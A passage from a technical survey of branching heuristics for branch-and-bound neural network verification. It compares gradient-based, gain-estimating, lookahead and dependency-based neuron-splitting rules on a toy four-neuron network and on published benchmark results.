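A chain of two neurons shows how much the results can differ. The input x runs from −1 to 1, the first neuron receives x, the second receives 2h₁ − 1, and f = 5 − 4h₂. Both neurons receive values between −1 and 1, so both upper lines have slope 1/2. The coefficient on h₂ is −4 in every version because no ReLU lies between h₂ and f, but the coefficient on h₁ differs between versions.

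| Quantity | Slope of the second neuron | Result for h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at x = 0.75 | 1 | −8 |
| Range over the region | [0, 1] | −8 to 0 |
| Bound coefficient | 1/2 | −4 |

Scoring by the largest absolute value in the range gives the first neuron twice the score of the second. Scoring by bound coefficient gives them equal scores, and scoring by the gradient at x = 0.25 gives the first neuron a score of zero.

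### From ReluVal to Neurify

ReluVal, a tool presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), introduced gradient ranges over a region to verification. Its forward pass stores a slope range for each neuron, and its backward pass computes a gradient range for each input. ReluVal splits inputs rather than neurons, halving the interval of the input with the largest smear value, which is the largest absolute gradient in the range multiplied by the interval's width. The paper's pseudocode uses only the upper end of the range, which would rank an input whose gradient lies between −10 and −9 below one whose gradient lies between 0 and 1. ReluVal also uses the range to detect when the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, in which case it checks only the two end values of that input.

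On collision-avoidance networks, choosing inputs this way instead of taking them in sequence reduced the tree's average depth by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. A small change in depth can have a large effect on running time because each extra level can double the number of subproblems.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to neurons. Their tool, Neurify, is the origin of gradient-based neuron splitting. It first bounds the output with a linear relaxation and lists the unstable neurons, which the paper calls overestimated nodes. It then computes the gradient of the output with respect to the value entering each of them and splits the neuron with the largest gradient first. The paper states this rule in words and borrows the computation from ReluVal. Written out, the score is

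s_j = max(|g_lo|, |g_hi|),

where g_lo and g_hi are the ends of the gradient range at z_j. Liu and colleagues confirm in their survey that Neurify computes slope bounds in the forward pass for a later backward analysis, as ReluVal does. But Neurify's rule, as described, has no factor for the width of the neuron's interval or for the size of its relaxation error.

After choosing a neuron, Neurify follows the usual branch-and-bound steps, with a linear-programming solver checking the two subproblems.

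Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting on a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 random images. Splitting reduced the number of undecided images from 58 to 12 at a perturbation radius of 5, apparently on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and from 100 to 45 at a radius of 25. All 20 images that Neurify decided at radius 15 and all 55 that it decided at radius 25 had counterexamples, so at these radii splitting helped to refute properties but proved none. The experiment compared splitting only with no splitting, so it can't show whether ranking by gradient was better than another order.

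### Gradient size on the four-neuron network

The four-neuron network shows what a score based only on size can miss. In terms of f, it is

f = 3.2 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c) − 3 ReLU(d).

The gradient ranges at the neurons' inputs are 0 to 1 for a, −1 to 0 for b and c, and −3 to 0 for d. Neurify's score is therefore 3 for d and 1 for each of the others, so the rule splits d first. Splitting d leaves the bound on y in the worse child unchanged at 3.35.

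The neurons a, b and c then tie. If the verifier breaks ties at random, the proof has 14/3 leaves on average, or about 4.67. Random selection from the start averages 4.33 leaves, so the gradient score does slightly worse than random selection in this network. The shortest proof has 3 leaves.

Using another kind of gradient doesn't help. The bound coefficients are 1 for a, −1 for b and c, and −3 for d, so d still has the largest in magnitude. The network's own gradient at the centre of the box is 1 for a and 0 for the rest, because b and c are inactive there and d is exactly at zero. That rule would pick a, which the shortest proof doesn't split either. Multiplying the gradient by an overall measure of looseness isn't enough, because d still scores highest. The scores for a, b, c and d are 4, 2, 2 and 6 when the factor is the width of each interval, and 0.91, 0.375, 0.375 and 1.5 when it is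 the widest gap between the upper line and the ReLU.

Neuron d has the highest score every time except at the centre, because its weight is large and its triangle relaxation is loose in the middle. But all the error in the bound comes from b and c, and finding that out requires looking at where the relaxation fails.

### The Directional Relaxation Gap rule

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes the Directional Relaxation Gap rule. The rule combines the bound coefficient with the relaxation error at a spurious counterexample, which is an input where the relaxation allows a violation but the real network doesn't produce one.

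The rule obtains it from the linear bound f(x) ≥ w·x + c that the backward pass has already computed. A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient shows which one:

x*_k = lower limit of input k if w_k ≥ 0, upper limit if w_k < 0.

The paper considers two other ways to find such a point. Linear programming would give the exact minimum of the relaxed problem, but its solvers run mostly on CPUs and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. An adversarial attack, which searches for a violation by following the gradient, is faster, but when it fails it returns an input that satisfies the property, which doesn't show where the relaxation goes wrong. The corner formula needs almost no extra computation. However, it takes only the box into account, so after a few splits x* may lie outside the subproblem. The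 paper doesn't discuss this limitation.

If x* is not a real counterexample, the verifier calculates the value z*_j entering each unstable neuron and the score

score_j = |A_j| · [u(z*_j − l)/(u − l) − max(0, z*_j)] if A_j < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The bracketed term is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at that point, so the score multiplies the neuron's influence on the bound by the relaxation error there.

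Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because their error comes from the lower line, and the verifier can tune that line's slope α without splitting. The pre-activation bounds determine the upper line, so only a split or tighter bounds can improve it.

An example in the paper compares two neurons with equal weights, one with the interval [−2, 18] and the other with [−4, 4]. A rule based on width would choose the first. Suppose that at the spurious counterexample the first neuron receives 8 and the second receives 0. The first neuron's upper line, 0.9z + 1.8, gives 9 where the ReLU gives 8, a gap of 1.0. The second neuron's upper line, 0.5z + 2, gives 2 where the ReLU gives 0, a gap of 2.0, so splitting the narrower neuron removes twice as much error.

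This example is a good argument against using width, but it does not yet justify using the counterexample, because the first neuron's largest gap is 1.8, already less than 2.0. Changing the first interval to [−4, 12] makes it matter where the gap is measured. The largest gap is then 3, which would rank this neuron first, while the gap at z = 8 is still only 1.

### Why the coefficient should come from the relaxation

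The paper gives three reasons for preferring the bound coefficient to the network's own gradient. First, the split has to tighten the relaxation, and the coefficients describe the relaxation. Second, the coefficients are already computed, whereas the gradient takes another backward pass. Third, the gradient vanishes at inactive neurons, which the paper calls dead zones.

The four-neuron network illustrates the last point. One minimum of the relaxed problem is at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 1. At this point, neuron c receives an input of −0.1, so the real neuron is inactive and its gradient is 0. The upper line of the relaxation still allows c an output of 0.35, and this gap accounts for the entire error in the bound. Multiplying the gap by the true gradient would give c a score of zero, but using the bound coefficient of −1 instead gives it 0.35, while a, b and d all score zero. After the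 verifier splits c, the relaxed minimum of the remaining child moves to x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −1, where b scores 0.35 and the others score zero. The rule therefore finds the three-leaf proof, provided it uses an exact minimum of the relaxed problem.

The gradient-based score fails on this network when it is computed with the corner formula. Each of b, c and d depends on a single input, so at any corner of the box each is at one end of its interval, where the upper line touches the ReLU. Neuron a has a positive coefficient, so all four scores are zero and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. This failure should be much less common in image classifiers, where neurons usually combine many inputs and seldom reach an end of their interval at x*. But the example shows that the corner is only a substitute for the point where the triangle relaxation is at its worst.

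Bound coefficients can also have dead zones. If a neuron has a positive coefficient and its lower line has slope α = 0, the backward pass multiplies that coefficient by zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to the coefficients in earlier layers.

### Experiments on image classifiers

The 2026 paper tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs. It compared the full rule with versions that each changed one component, and with two established rules, BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR estimates the gain from a split, while FSB simulates splits on a shortlist of ReLUs.

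| Rule | Deep model: mean branches (median), mean time | Wide model: mean branches (median), mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Directional Relaxation Gap | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s |
| With the network's own gradient | 310,939 (44), 212.1 s | 695,209 (984,787), 398.0 s |
| With the gap at the centre of the box | 11 (0), 7.5 s | 79,847 (4), 45.1 s |
| With the upper line's intercept as the gap | 11,385 (0), 14.9 s | 96,097 (3), 55.2 s |
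| BaBSR | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s |
| FSB | 6 (0), 10.3 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |

When the score used the network's own gradient at x* instead of the bound coefficient, verifying the Deep model took a mean of about 311,000 branches but a median of only 44, so a minority of very large searches accounted for most of the mean. On the Wide model the median was close to a million, so the gradient failed on typical problems, not only on a few hard ones.

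The paper attributes the failure to gradients that vanish or become noisy in deep networks. That doesn't fit the results well, because the failure was worse on the Wide model. Dead zones are a more plausible explanation, since they can occur at any depth.

Where the gap was measured mattered less than where the coefficient came from. Measuring the gap at the centre of the box instead of at x* added only three branches on the Deep model, but made the average tree about 50% larger on the Wide one. Using the intercept, which is the neuron's widest gap, considerably increased the mean tree size on both models, though it gave the smallest median of the four variants on the Wide model.

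On the Wide model, a few very large trees made the full rule's mean branch count 58% larger than BaBSR's, even though its median was smaller (4 branches against 5) and it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems. It also timed out on 4% of the problems, compared with 3% for BaBSR. If a timed-out run covers about a million branches, as the gradient version's median suggests, one more timeout per 100 problems would explain about half of the difference in means. Someone verifying a batch of properties under a fixed time budget may care more about those few large trees than about the typical case.

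On a third CIFAR-10 classifier, called Base, the rule needed fewer branches than BaBSR, with a mean of 48,757 against 63,474 and a median of 50 against 52. On an MNIST classifier where most problems needed no splitting, it was slightly slower, averaging 9.64 seconds against 8.53.

A separate experiment compared the one-sided rule, which ignores the lower line, with a version that scored the gap to the lower line when the coefficient was positive and the gap to the upper line when it was negative. On problems that both versions solved, the one-sided rule needed an average of 578 branches against the alternative's 43,855 on the Base model, 227 against 1,334 on the Wide model, and 9 against 976 on the Deep model. The one-sided rule did worse on only one problem, which was on the Base model. The paper's overall totals don't match the results for each model, so the figures for each model are safer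 to use. These figures support the argument for splitting where the verifier can't reduce the error by tuning α, at least in a verifier that tunes it.

### The gradient of the enclosure

A derivative can also measure how the size of the computed output set changes with each source of uncertainty. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses this idea in CORA. It represents the possible outputs by a zonotope, a set in which every point is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Each input and the relaxation error of each unstable neuron contribute a generator.

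As the size F of this set they take the square root of the sum of the squares of all the generators' entries. The scores are

input i: r_i · ∂F/∂r_i,  neuron j: e_j · ∂F/∂e_j,

where r_i is half the width of the input's interval and e_j is half the width of the neuron's relaxation error. CORA splits whichever input or neuron has the highest score. The rule it replaces uses the same factors r_i and e_j but multiplies them by the size of the network's local gradient, computed at the centre of the input set.

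Koller and colleagues compared the two on ACAS Xu and on safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences.

| Benchmark | Score | Solved | Proved / refuted | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | local gradient | 98.4% | 136 / 47 | 8,580.5 | 1.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | enclosure gradient | 99.5% | 138 / 47 | 620.3 | 0.8 s |
| safeNLP | local gradient | 87.4% | 297 / 647 | 6,334.1 | 0.4 s |
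| safeNLP | enclosure gradient | 89.2% | 311 / 652 | 1,478.1 | 0.3 s |

The average number of subproblems fell by a factor of about 14 on ACAS Xu and about 4 on safeNLP. The number of problems solved changed by only two on ACAS Xu and 19 on safeNLP, because the version using the local gradient already solved most of them within the time limit. The averages probably cover only the problems that both versions solved. Koller and colleagues say this about most of their other comparisons, and the same configuration has a slightly different average, 651.5, in another of their ACAS Xu tests.

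These results are consistent with the 2026 ablation, where a derivative of the relaxation was a better guide than a derivative of the network. They are weaker evidence about choosing neurons, because CORA also splits inputs and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so input splits may account for much of the improvement.

The size of the output set also doesn't depend on the property being verified. On the four-neuron network, if the relaxation's slopes are held fixed when taking the derivative, the input x₃ has the highest score. Splitting the range of x₃ in half at zero is the same as splitting d. The rule picks the largest source of uncertainty in y, but that uncertainty isn't what prevents the proof.

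### When a gradient is informative and when it misleads

The three quantities agree at a neuron's output when every neuron in the later layers is stable, because they differ only in the slopes of unstable neurons. They therefore always agree in the last hidden layer. They also tend to agree deep in the search tree, where splits have fixed the states of many neurons. Near the top of the tree, and in early layers, many unstable neurons lie between a neuron and the output, so the network's own gradient can change completely from one input to the next.

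A gradient is useful for discarding neurons that hardly affect the property. In the altered version of the four-neuron network, where d has a weight of 0.1 and the target is 0.3, Neurify's score now ranks d last, with a, b and c tied ahead of it. With random tie-breaking, the proof has about 3.67 leaves on average, compared with 5.58 for random selection, because the rule never splits d. Ranking by influence works here because the proof doesn't need to split d, the neuron with little influence.

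Computing gradient ranges over a region avoids having to choose a point, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose a neuron feeds two later neurons that always switch together and whose contributions to f cancel. The true gradient is zero everywhere, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons' slopes as independent and returns a range around zero. Rubies-Royo and colleagues add that even when some input attains the largest gradient, it may do so only in a very small region.

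Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested an alternative to ReluVal's gradient-based smear rule on ACAS Xu, using input splits only. Their rule uses shadow prices, the rates at which the optimum of a linear program changes as its constraints move, to estimate how halving each input would change the bounds l and u of every neuron. It then splits the input with the smallest estimated sum of u · |l| over the unstable neurons. In the same implementation, this rule took less time than the smear rule on eight of the ten properties. On the property about an intruder directly ahead and approaching, it reduced the number of nodes from 464 to 164. On another property, tested on a single network, the smear rule was better, with 95 nodes against 245.

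Whether a rule is called "gradient-based" is a poor guide to its quality. The 2026 paper calls BaBSR gradient-based, but Davis and colleagues describe it as solving a simple surrogate relaxation for each candidate. They also warn that rules relying on quick, local information risk ineffective splits because they don't evaluate the longer-term effect. The Directional Relaxation Gap carries the same risk. It measures the error at one point before the split, but after the split the relaxed minimum can move to another point where the bound is just as low.

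## Estimating or simulating the gain in the bound

A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a neuron, but a split helps a proof only if it raises the lower bound on f. Suppose one neuron has the interval [−0.01, 10] and a bound coefficient of −4, while a second has the interval [−5, 5] and a coefficient of −1. Ranking by coefficient size puts the first neuron on top. Its upper line is never more than about 0.01 above the ReLU, so removing that error directly adds at most 0.04 to the bound. The second neuron's gap reaches 2.5, so removing it can directly add up to 2.5.

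The most thorough way to measure the gain is strong branching, a method from integer programming that computes the bounds of both children for every candidate and keeps the best split. With 1,300 unstable neurons, a verifier would have to compute 2,600 bounds before each split. Most current verifiers approximate strong branching, either by estimating every gain at once or by simulating a few promising splits.

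### The BaBSR score, term by term

Bunel and colleagues introduced BaBSR, which estimates the gain for all unstable neurons from a single backward pass. They adapted it from their rule for input splits, which computes a fast bound for both halves of every input range and splits the input whose worse half has the highest bound. Doing the same for ReLUs would take two passes per neuron, so BaBSR keeps only the parts of the bound that change at the neuron itself.

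Let z be the value entering a neuron, q the constant in z, h the neuron's output and A the coefficient on h in the lower bound. Write r = u/(u − l) for the slope of the upper line and g = −ul/(u − l) for its widest gap above the ReLU. BaBSR relies on a fast bounding method by Wong and Kolter, in which the lower line has the same slope as the upper one. The backward pass therefore replaces h as follows:

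h → rz + g if A < 0,  h → rz if A ≥ 0.

Since z contains the constant q, the neuron contributes these constants to the bound:

rAq + g · min(A, 0).

If a split fixes the neuron inactive, h is zero and the contribution disappears. If the split fixes it active, h equals z and the contribution becomes Aq. Subtracting the old contribution from the new one gives two estimated gains:

gain if inactive = −rAq + g · max(−A, 0),

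gain if active = (1 − r)Aq + g · max(−A, 0).

The last term is the same in both. It is the relaxation error that any split of this neuron removes, and it is zero when A is positive because the bound then doesn't use the upper line. The other term accounts for the change of slope from r to 0 or 1. BaBSR takes the smaller gain and ignores its sign:

score = |min(gain if inactive, gain if active)|.

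Neuron c of the four-neuron network has l = −1.5, u = 0.5, q = −0.5 and A = −1. Its slope r is 0.25 and its gap g is 0.375, so it contributes 0.125 − 0.375 = −0.25 to the bound. Fixing the neuron inactive removes that contribution, for an estimated gain of 0.25. Fixing it active changes the contribution to 0.5, for an estimated gain of 0.75. The neuron's score is 0.25.

In convolutional networks, Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest layer, where most weights are zero, often improve the bound only slightly, so they exclude that layer until all other scores are small. They also recommend switching to another method when the best scores are close to zero, such as random selection that favours the less sparse layers.

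### What the estimate leaves out

Changing a neuron's slope also changes the coefficients of everything before it, including the inputs. BaBSR omits these changes. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the two terms it keeps usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes.

In the four-neuron network they don't dominate. For neuron d, with A = −3 and q = 0, BaBSR estimates a gain of 1.5 in both children. But the bound also contains the term −1.5x₃. Fixing d active changes this term to −3x₃, which lowers the bound by another 1.5 at x₃ = 1 and cancels the estimated gain. Fixing d inactive removes the term and doubles the gain to 3. BaBSR therefore rates d as a balanced split, although only the inactive child improves the bound.

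| Neuron | Estimated gain if inactive | Estimated gain if active | BaBSR score | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| d | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

For neuron a, the smaller estimated gain is −0.39, although adding a constraint can never lower the true minimum of the triangle relaxation. BaBSR ignores the sign and gives a a score of 0.39, which puts it ahead of b and c. The rule therefore splits d, then a, then b and c, and needs five leaves, more than the average of 4.33 for random splitting.

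The estimate also assumes that the other neurons' intervals stay the same. Bunel and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic networks whose neurons are highly correlated within each layer, where BaBSR was among the slowest ReLU-splitting methods. In such a layer, fixing one neuron noticeably changes the bounds of its neighbours, and in the extreme case fixes their states too. A version that used linear programming to tighten the bounds of one layer after each split did better. But tighter bounds also help the proof directly, so this result doesn't isolate the quality of the splitting choices.

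Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimate also becomes less reliable deep in the tree. On an MNIST classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was much faster than a MILP solver on easy properties but slightly slower on the hardest ones. On a larger classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR was faster throughout. Each linear program took much longer on the larger classifier, so the search made at most a tenth as many splits before the time limit and may never have reached the depth where the scores become unreliable. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared whole tools, so the solver's own techniques could also explain its advantage on the hardest properties.

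### Why some authors call BaBSR gradient-based

BaBSR combines A with the neuron's interval and constant to estimate how far the bound will move, so in a comparison of rules it belongs with the approximations of strong branching. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes it this way and notes that computing all of BaBSR's scores takes only one backward pass. Authors who classify rules by this computation group BaBSR with Neurify, because the same kind of backward pass produces a gradient.

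### Filtered Smart Branching

The same 2021 paper introduced Filtered Smart Branching (FSB). Later papers differ on which paper they credit for it. Davis and colleagues, for instance, credit *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, another 2021 paper led by De Palma, but the Lagrangian decomposition paper presents FSB as new and defines it in full.

FSB first chooses at most two candidates from each layer. One has the highest value of a modified BaBSR score. The other has the highest value of g · max(−A, 0), the relaxation error that the split removes. FSB then simulates both children of every candidate. It computes a lower bound for each child with two fast methods, keeps the better result, and splits the neuron for which

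min(f₁, f₂)

is largest, where f₁ and f₂ are the bounds of the two children. A network with three hidden layers has at most six candidates, so a decision takes bounds for at most 12 subproblems, even if thousands of neurons are unstable.

De Palma and colleagues modify the BaBSR score by replacing a maximum in their formula with a minimum. This makes the score use the larger gain instead of the smaller one, contrary to their claim that it favours splits that improve both children. The reason is that their formula subtracts the new contribution from the old one, so each gain appears with a minus sign and the maximum selects the smaller gain. FSB's preference for balance comes from the simulation, which compares the worse child of each split.

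The modified score may still be better than the original, because the larger of the two estimated gains is never negative. In the four-neuron network, the modified score ranks b and c ahead of a. Splitting in the resulting order, d, b, c, needs four leaves instead of five.

The simulation can't improve on this order. The network has only one hidden layer, and d has the highest value on both measures, so d is the only candidate on FSB's first shortlist. Simulating all four neurons wouldn't help either, because with exact triangle bounds the worse child stays at 3.35 after every first split, so all four tie on FSB's test.

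### Four rules in the same verifier

De Palma and colleagues compared FSB, BaBSR, the modified BaBSR score and a learned rule using the same bounding method. They tested 100 robustness properties on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit per property.

| Rule | Base: mean time, subproblems, timeouts | Wide: mean time, subproblems, timeouts | Deep: mean time, subproblems, timeouts |
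|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 146,700, 20% | 524 s, 67,496, 11% | 234 s, 15,443, 4% |
| Modified BaBSR score | 704 s, 125,989, 17% | 300 s, 38,477, 6% | 256 s, 13,573, 4% |
| Learned rule | 634 s, 92,904, 14% | 275 s, 25,337, 6% | 88 s, 3,959, 1% |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434, 12% | 247 s, 20,324, 6% | 32 s, 1,702, 0% |

FSB had the smallest mean tree size and the shortest mean time on all three networks. On Deep, it used about a ninth of BaBSR's subproblems and a seventh of its time. The difference between the modified score and FSB shows that much of the gain came from the simulation, especially on Deep.

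The mean times depend heavily on timeouts, because De Palma and colleagues count each one as a full hour. On Base, timeouts account for 720 of BaBSR's 823 seconds and 432 of FSB's 546. Each rule averaged about 130 seconds on the properties it solved, so FSB's advantage on Base is mainly that it solves eight more properties out of 100.

The choice of problems may also favour the newer rules. Lu and Kumar, who created the benchmark, adjusted each image's perturbation radius to give the problem a certain difficulty for BaBSR. This removes problems that are trivial or hopeless for every method, but it also selects cases on which BaBSR happened to do badly. A different rule could beat BaBSR on these cases without being better in general.

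The learned rule comes from Lu and Kumar, who in 2019 trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. The graph has the same neurons and connections as the network being verified, and its features include each neuron's bounds and bias and the solution of the relaxed problem. After several forward and backward passes along the connections, the graph network scores every candidate. Lu and Kumar reported that their rule reduced both the number of branches and the running time by about 50% compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. A graph network trained on small classifiers also worked on larger ones.

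FSB largely removed the reason for this approach, since its results in the 2021 comparison ranged from slightly to much better without any training. De Palma and colleagues retrained the graph network for their own bounding method but omitted fine-tuning during the search, because Lu and Kumar had found that fine-tuning helped only modestly. Davis and colleagues note that a learned rule usually depends on the distribution of its training data, but suggest it could still help choose the shortlist.

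### DeepSplit and the effect on later neurons

BaBSR measures how the bound changes at the split neuron, but tighter bounds on that neuron also shrink the triangle relaxations of later neurons. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) proposed a score that includes this indirect effect.

Their bounding method gives every unstable neuron an error, equal to the largest distance between its upper and lower lines, and passes the errors forward through the network. Let ε_ik be neuron i's error when it reaches a later neuron k. Splitting i removes this error. The direct score, s_dir(i), measures how much i's own error loosens the output bound, counting only errors that push the bound in the harmful direction.

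To estimate the indirect effect, DeepSplit asks how close the split would bring k to becoming stable. If ε_ik is positive, the split lowers k's upper bound by roughly ε_ik. Lowering it by the full amount u_k would make k inactive and remove all of k's relaxation error. DeepSplit therefore assumes that the split removes the fraction

α_ik = ε_ik/u_k if ε_ik ≥ 0,  α_ik = ε_ik/l_k if ε_ik < 0.

The complete score is

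s(i) = s_dir(i) + Σ_k α_ik s(k),

where the sum runs over all neurons in later hidden layers. The calculation starts at the last hidden layer, where only the direct score exists, and works backwards. Suppose a neuron has a direct score of 0.2 and sends an error of 0.5 to a later neuron whose upper bound is 2 and whose score is 4. The split removes an estimated quarter of the later neuron's error, which is worth 1, and the total score is 1.2. A rule that considers only direct effects would rank this neuron below one with a direct score of 0.8 and no influence on later neurons.

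The fraction is only a rough guide, because the area of a triangle doesn't shrink in exact proportion to one of its bounds and several earlier neurons may contribute to the same improvement. Henriksen and Lomuscio also ignore the change of slope at the split neuron, because in their experience it had little influence. BaBSR's terms in q are meant to account for this change.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect score on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. DeepSplit solved the same 75 cases with and without the score, but using it reduced the average number of branches explored from 174,040 to 8,643 and the time from 429.9 to 31.6 seconds. This difference is surprisingly large for such a shallow network, where only neurons in the first hidden layer can influence later hidden neurons.

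Part of the difference could come from input splits. DeepSplit can also split inputs near the top of the tree, and an input has no error of its own, so its entire score is indirect. Switching off the indirect score gives every input a score of zero, which leaves no basis for choosing one. Henriksen and Lomuscio don't report how often DeepSplit split inputs, but with 784 pixels such splits were probably rare.

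The same experiment also shows how much any branching rule depends on the bounds, since better bounds shrank the tree more than the indirect score did. When Henriksen and Lomuscio kept the full score but removed one of the tool's two bounding methods, the average rose to about 1.5 million branches and three cases remained unsolved.

DeepSplit's main idea doesn't apply to the four-neuron network because the network has no second hidden layer. Only the direct scores remain, and d again ranks first.

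### Adjusting the gain for its cost

The modified BaBSR score produced smaller trees on average than BaBSR on Deep but took 256 seconds instead of 234. De Palma and colleagues explain that it tended to split neurons in earlier layers. After such a split, their verifier had to recompute the pre-activation bounds of all later layers. On Base, a split in the first layer requires up to 2,248 new bounds, one in the second layer up to 200, and one in the last hidden layer none. Two splits with the same gain can therefore require very different amounts of computation.

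MN-BaB, the verifier presented in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses cost-adjusted branching, which corrects the expected improvement in the bound for the expected computation. A verifier can apply this correction to any score that estimates a gain. A neuron in a late layer can then outrank one in an early layer with a somewhat larger estimated gain.

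MN-BaB also estimates the gain differently, because it uses multi-neuron constraints. These limit the joint behaviour of several ReLUs and so exclude combinations that separate triangles allow. BaBSR and FSB estimate the gain under single-neuron relaxations, so they may favour splitting a neuron whose relaxation error the joint constraints have already removed. MN-BaB instead uses the multipliers that its optimiser assigns to the constraints. A multiplier is positive only if its constraint affects the current bound. Each neuron's score adds up how strongly these active constraints depend on its input and output. The score measures how much a neuron affects the current bound rather than the gain from splitting it, so in that respect it is closer to a gradient than FSB's score is.

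### Looking two splits ahead

Davis and colleagues describe FSB as lookahead with a depth of one, because it simulates a single split before each decision. In July 2026 they extended this to two splits in α,β-CROWN, where FSB is the standard rule. Their version simulates splitting each of the 15 neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. In each child, the verifier then uses a quicker rule to choose another neuron and simulates that split too. Each candidate requires six simulated subproblems, two at the first level and four at the second, so one decision requires 90.

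The score for a candidate is

S₀ + λ · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S₀ measures the immediate progress, S⁺ and S⁻ measure the progress from the next split in the two children, and λ is 0.5. Suppose one candidate has an immediate score of 3 and later scores of 2 and 2, while another has 3.2 followed by 4 and 0. FSB's single step would favour 3.2. With lookahead the totals are 3.4 and 3.2, so the candidate with balanced follow-up splits wins.

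The verifier uses lookahead for the first five rounds and then returns to FSB. Davis and colleagues compared this combination with FSB alone on six image classifiers. The table covers only properties that the verifier proved by branch and bound, leaving out those it settled with an attack or the initial relaxation.

| Network | Proved: FSB, lookahead | Mean time: FSB, lookahead | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
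| CIFAR100 | 90, 90 | 23.34 s, 19.58 s | 16.1% |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 19, 20 | 69.51 s, 64.27 s | 24.3% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32, 32 | 19.10 s, 15.08 s | 21.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47, 47 | 19.77 s, 16.54 s | 16.3% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 107, 107 | 14.77 s, 11.53 s | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 116, 117 | 26.11 s, 22.74 s | 15.4% |

The speedups are reordered here because the paper appears to list the last four in reverse. In this order, they match the mean times wherever both rules proved the same number of properties. On CIFAR10-ResNet and TinyImageNet, lookahead proved one more property, and a slow extra proof raises its mean time. The speedups for these two networks probably cover only the properties that both rules proved.

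Lookahead gave a moderate speedup of 15 to 24% on every network without reducing the number of proofs. Across all 1,072 problems, including those that needed no branching, it raised the number solved only from 617 to 619. The faster search evidently brings few additional problems within the time limits of 200 to 450 seconds.

Five rounds of lookahead gave the shortest mean time on four of the six networks, and ten rounds on the other two. A verifier could choose the number of rounds according to the problem, but Davis and colleagues don't propose a way to do so.

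Simulating more levels can't fully compensate for a weak rule inside the simulation. For the four-neuron network, two steps are enough only if the verifier chooses the second neuron well. Trying every pair would show that splitting b and then c closes all branches. But if BaBSR chooses the second neuron, it picks d after b, and a leaf at 3.35 remains. Such a leaf also remains after every other first split when BaBSR chooses second, so comparing the worst leaves still gives a four-way tie.

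### When a better decision is worth its time

How much a slow rule must reduce the tree can be estimated with a simple model. If a search makes N splits, each decision takes time D, and bounding the two children takes time B, the total time is about N(D + B). Suppose B is 10 milliseconds. To match the total time of a rule whose decisions take almost no time, a rule that spends 1 millisecond on each decision must reduce the number of splits by about 9%, and one that spends 10 milliseconds must halve it.

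FSB's simulations were easily worth the time in De Palma and colleagues' verifier, where choosing a neuron took a negligible share of the total. The verifier ran 100 iterations of an optimiser to bound each subproblem, while FSB's bounds needed only a backward pass. FSB's advantage shrinks when the verifier computes its own bounds faster or processes many subproblems at once on a GPU. In the 2026 tests of the Directional Relaxation Gap rule, for example, FSB built smaller trees than BaBSR on both the Wide and the Deep model, but on Wide it reduced the time by a smaller proportion than the tree size, and on Deep it was slightly slower.

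Lookahead avoids much of this problem by limiting the slow decisions to a few rounds. The time it takes stays roughly fixed, while the time it can save grows with the size of the tree below. It therefore suits hard problems best, and on an easy problem the simulations may take longer than the proof.

A verifier can also save time by doing less after each split. De Palma and colleagues kept FSB but computed the pre-activation bounds only once, at the root. On Base, the mean number of subproblems rose by 71%, from about 56,800 to 97,200, but the mean time fell by 14%, from 385 seconds to 329, because each subproblem took much less work. But the verifier no longer detects when a split shrinks the intervals of other neurons or fixes their states.

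## When one neuron's state forces another's

Fixing one neuron's state can determine the states of others, because neurons share inputs and feed into one another. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, call this relation a dependency. Neuron j depends on neuron i if one state of i forces a particular state of j for every input in the region. No input in the region can produce an activation pattern that violates a dependency, so a verifier can skip those patterns. Their tool, Venus, looks for dependencies while a MILP solver searches.

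### Four types within a layer

An intra-layer dependency links two neurons in the same layer. Each input in the region gives a point (z_i, z_j), where z_i and z_j are the values entering neurons i and j. Each quadrant of the plane corresponds to one combination of the neurons' states, and a dependency exists when one quadrant contains no points. For example, if no input makes both values positive, then j must be inactive whenever i is active.

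Botoeva and colleagues find an empty quadrant by checking only the axes. They bound z_i over the inputs where z_j is zero and z_j over the inputs where z_i is zero, then use the signs of these bounds to identify the type of dependency.

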